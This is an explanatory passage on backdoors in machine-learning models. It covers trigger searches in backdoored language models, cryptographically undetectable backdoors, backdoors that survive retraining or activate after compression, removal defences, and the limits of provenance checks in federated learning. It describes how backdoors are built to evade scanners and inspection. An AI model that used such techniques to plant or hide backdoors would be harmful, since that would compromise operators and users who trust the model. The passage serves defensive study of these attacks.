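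Many harmless-looking tokens also produced the behaviour. On one model, the typical random token made it comply with 53% of dangerous requests. Three methods that optimised a prompt step by step found only such general jailbreaks, never the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by also measuring how the model's refusal mechanism responds to each one. In their hardest case, there is no trigger word, and the model writes negatively about a certain person whenever that person comes up. A search through tokens cannot reveal this unless the defender already suspects who the target is.

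*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender has to assume the attacker's aim is known, although this assumption may seem generous to the defender. Like a backdoored model, a language model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" changes its behaviour in response to a phrase. Without a definition of harm, a scan would report many useful instructions as backdoors.

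### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a better scanner could ever solve the problem of detecting backdoors. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. In the black-box version of this definition, the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also sees all the weights.

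The black-box construction works for any classifier. It assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie much of cryptography. The attacker adds a small component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the model's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. In the paper's example, a loan applicant pays the attacker to learn which small details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

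Without the key, even an operator who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so trigger reconstruction must fail. However, the construction does not hide the signature check, so an inspector might notice it in the network.

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. One version concerns networks of the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

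Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden direction. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Detecting the hidden direction requires solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar result, based on a different hardness assumption, covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

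Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, which is right if it means that no efficient test can catch every backdoor. Their result concerns models that an attacker could actually build, unlike the NP-hardness result for edge-case backdoors. But the white-box proof does not cover modern language models, in which all layers are trained, and it does not show how well scanners find ordinary backdoors. The result also requires the attacker to control the training process or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned data lack this kind of protection against detection.

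Further training may not remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes it. A federation that trained the whole model would notice that training had no effect. A federation that froze the model and trained only adapters might not notice, because it would never try to change the frozen weights.

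### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Because a backdoor may be undetectable, an operator can try to make it harmless without having to find it. One method in the 2022 paper runs the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. This neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. In a federation, each client would also have to run the model several times for every prediction.

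*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea that, for some functions, a defender can work out the output for one input from the outputs for other, random inputs. If f is linear, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To find f(5) when f(x) = 3x, the defender can choose r = 40, ask for f(45) and f(40), and subtract 120 from 135. Tampering with the output for 5 has no effect because the defender never asks for it, and random inputs are rarely among the few that the attacker has changed.

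The method provably removes all backdoors from a model without needing its weights. But it assumes that the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one made of a few strong periodic patterns. There is no evident reason why the labels of photos or medical records should have this structure, so for most federations the result shows only that such removal is possible in principle.

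Practical methods do not guarantee that a backdoor is removed. Selective Amnesia, from the IARPA programme, first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels, which erases both its task and the backdoor. It then restores the task using a small set of correctly labelled inputs. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem. They score methods by multiplying the share of the attack success rate removed by the share of accuracy kept. The best entry on a leaderboard for language models scored 0.52 out of a possible 1.

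### How a federation complicates inspection

Neural Cleanse needs clean inputs, and a federated server may have none that resemble the clients' data. The clients have them but may lack the computing power. With the settings in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the search for triggers takes up to 300 optimisation steps per class, or 30,000 for a model with 100 classes, which is a lot for a phone. The server could instead search for candidate triggers using public images, so that each client would only count how often a candidate changes the model's answers on its own data. Secure aggregation could add up these counts. None of these studies tests this, and malicious clients could report false counts.

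The operator may not know the classes either, because many federations start from an encoder, which has no classes until someone adds a final layer. *BadEncoder* (2021) notes that Neural Cleanse cannot be applied directly to an encoder. It instead scanned classifiers built on backdoored encoders, and every score was below 2, the cutoff for flagging a backdoor.

A backdoor can also stay inactive until after the inspection. Phones often run compressed models, which store each weight with less precision. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), the full model usually passed Neural Cleanse, and the backdoor became active only after compression. Scanning the compressed version exposed it in four combinations of model and dataset, so operators should scan the version that clients will run. *Poison-then-Hide* describes image-encoder backdoors that fine-tuning activates.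 To detect these, the operator would have to scan the shared model again during training, which is possible even with secure aggregation.

All these scanners look for inputs that change a model's output suspiciously. A model that passes all of them could still contain a privacy backdoor like NeuroImprint, which the operator has to check for separately.

### What provenance can and cannot establish

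An operator can check a model's origin instead of examining the model itself. A publisher can sign a model file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the file has not changed since. This detects copies altered on a download site and lets each client confirm that it received the same file the operator scanned. But a valid signature does not rule out a backdoor, because the publisher may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data or inserted the backdoor deliberately.

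Microsoft also distinguishes malicious code in a model file, which malware scanners can look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code. A file can therefore be unsafe even if it has a valid signature and no malware.

Records of the training data allow a more thorough inspection, because an auditor with access to the data can look for poisoned examples. The records help only if they are complete, and those for the sketch classifier in the last section did not cover the downloaded model.

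Even a complete record may not be enough. In the white-box construction of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the attacker uses the agreed data and runs the agreed algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. A cryptographic proof that training followed the rules would therefore have to cover those numbers. The customer could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, in which case one honest server would be enough. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also assumes the customer specified the training procedure, but a federation that downloads a finished model usually had no say in it.

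Scanning and provenance provide different evidence. Suppose an operator puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and the model passes a scan that never raises a false alarm. If the scan detects 88% of backdoors of the kind the model might carry, the chance falls to about 0.12%. If the scan always misses that kind, the chance stays at 1%, and only better evidence about who trained the model, and how, can lower it.
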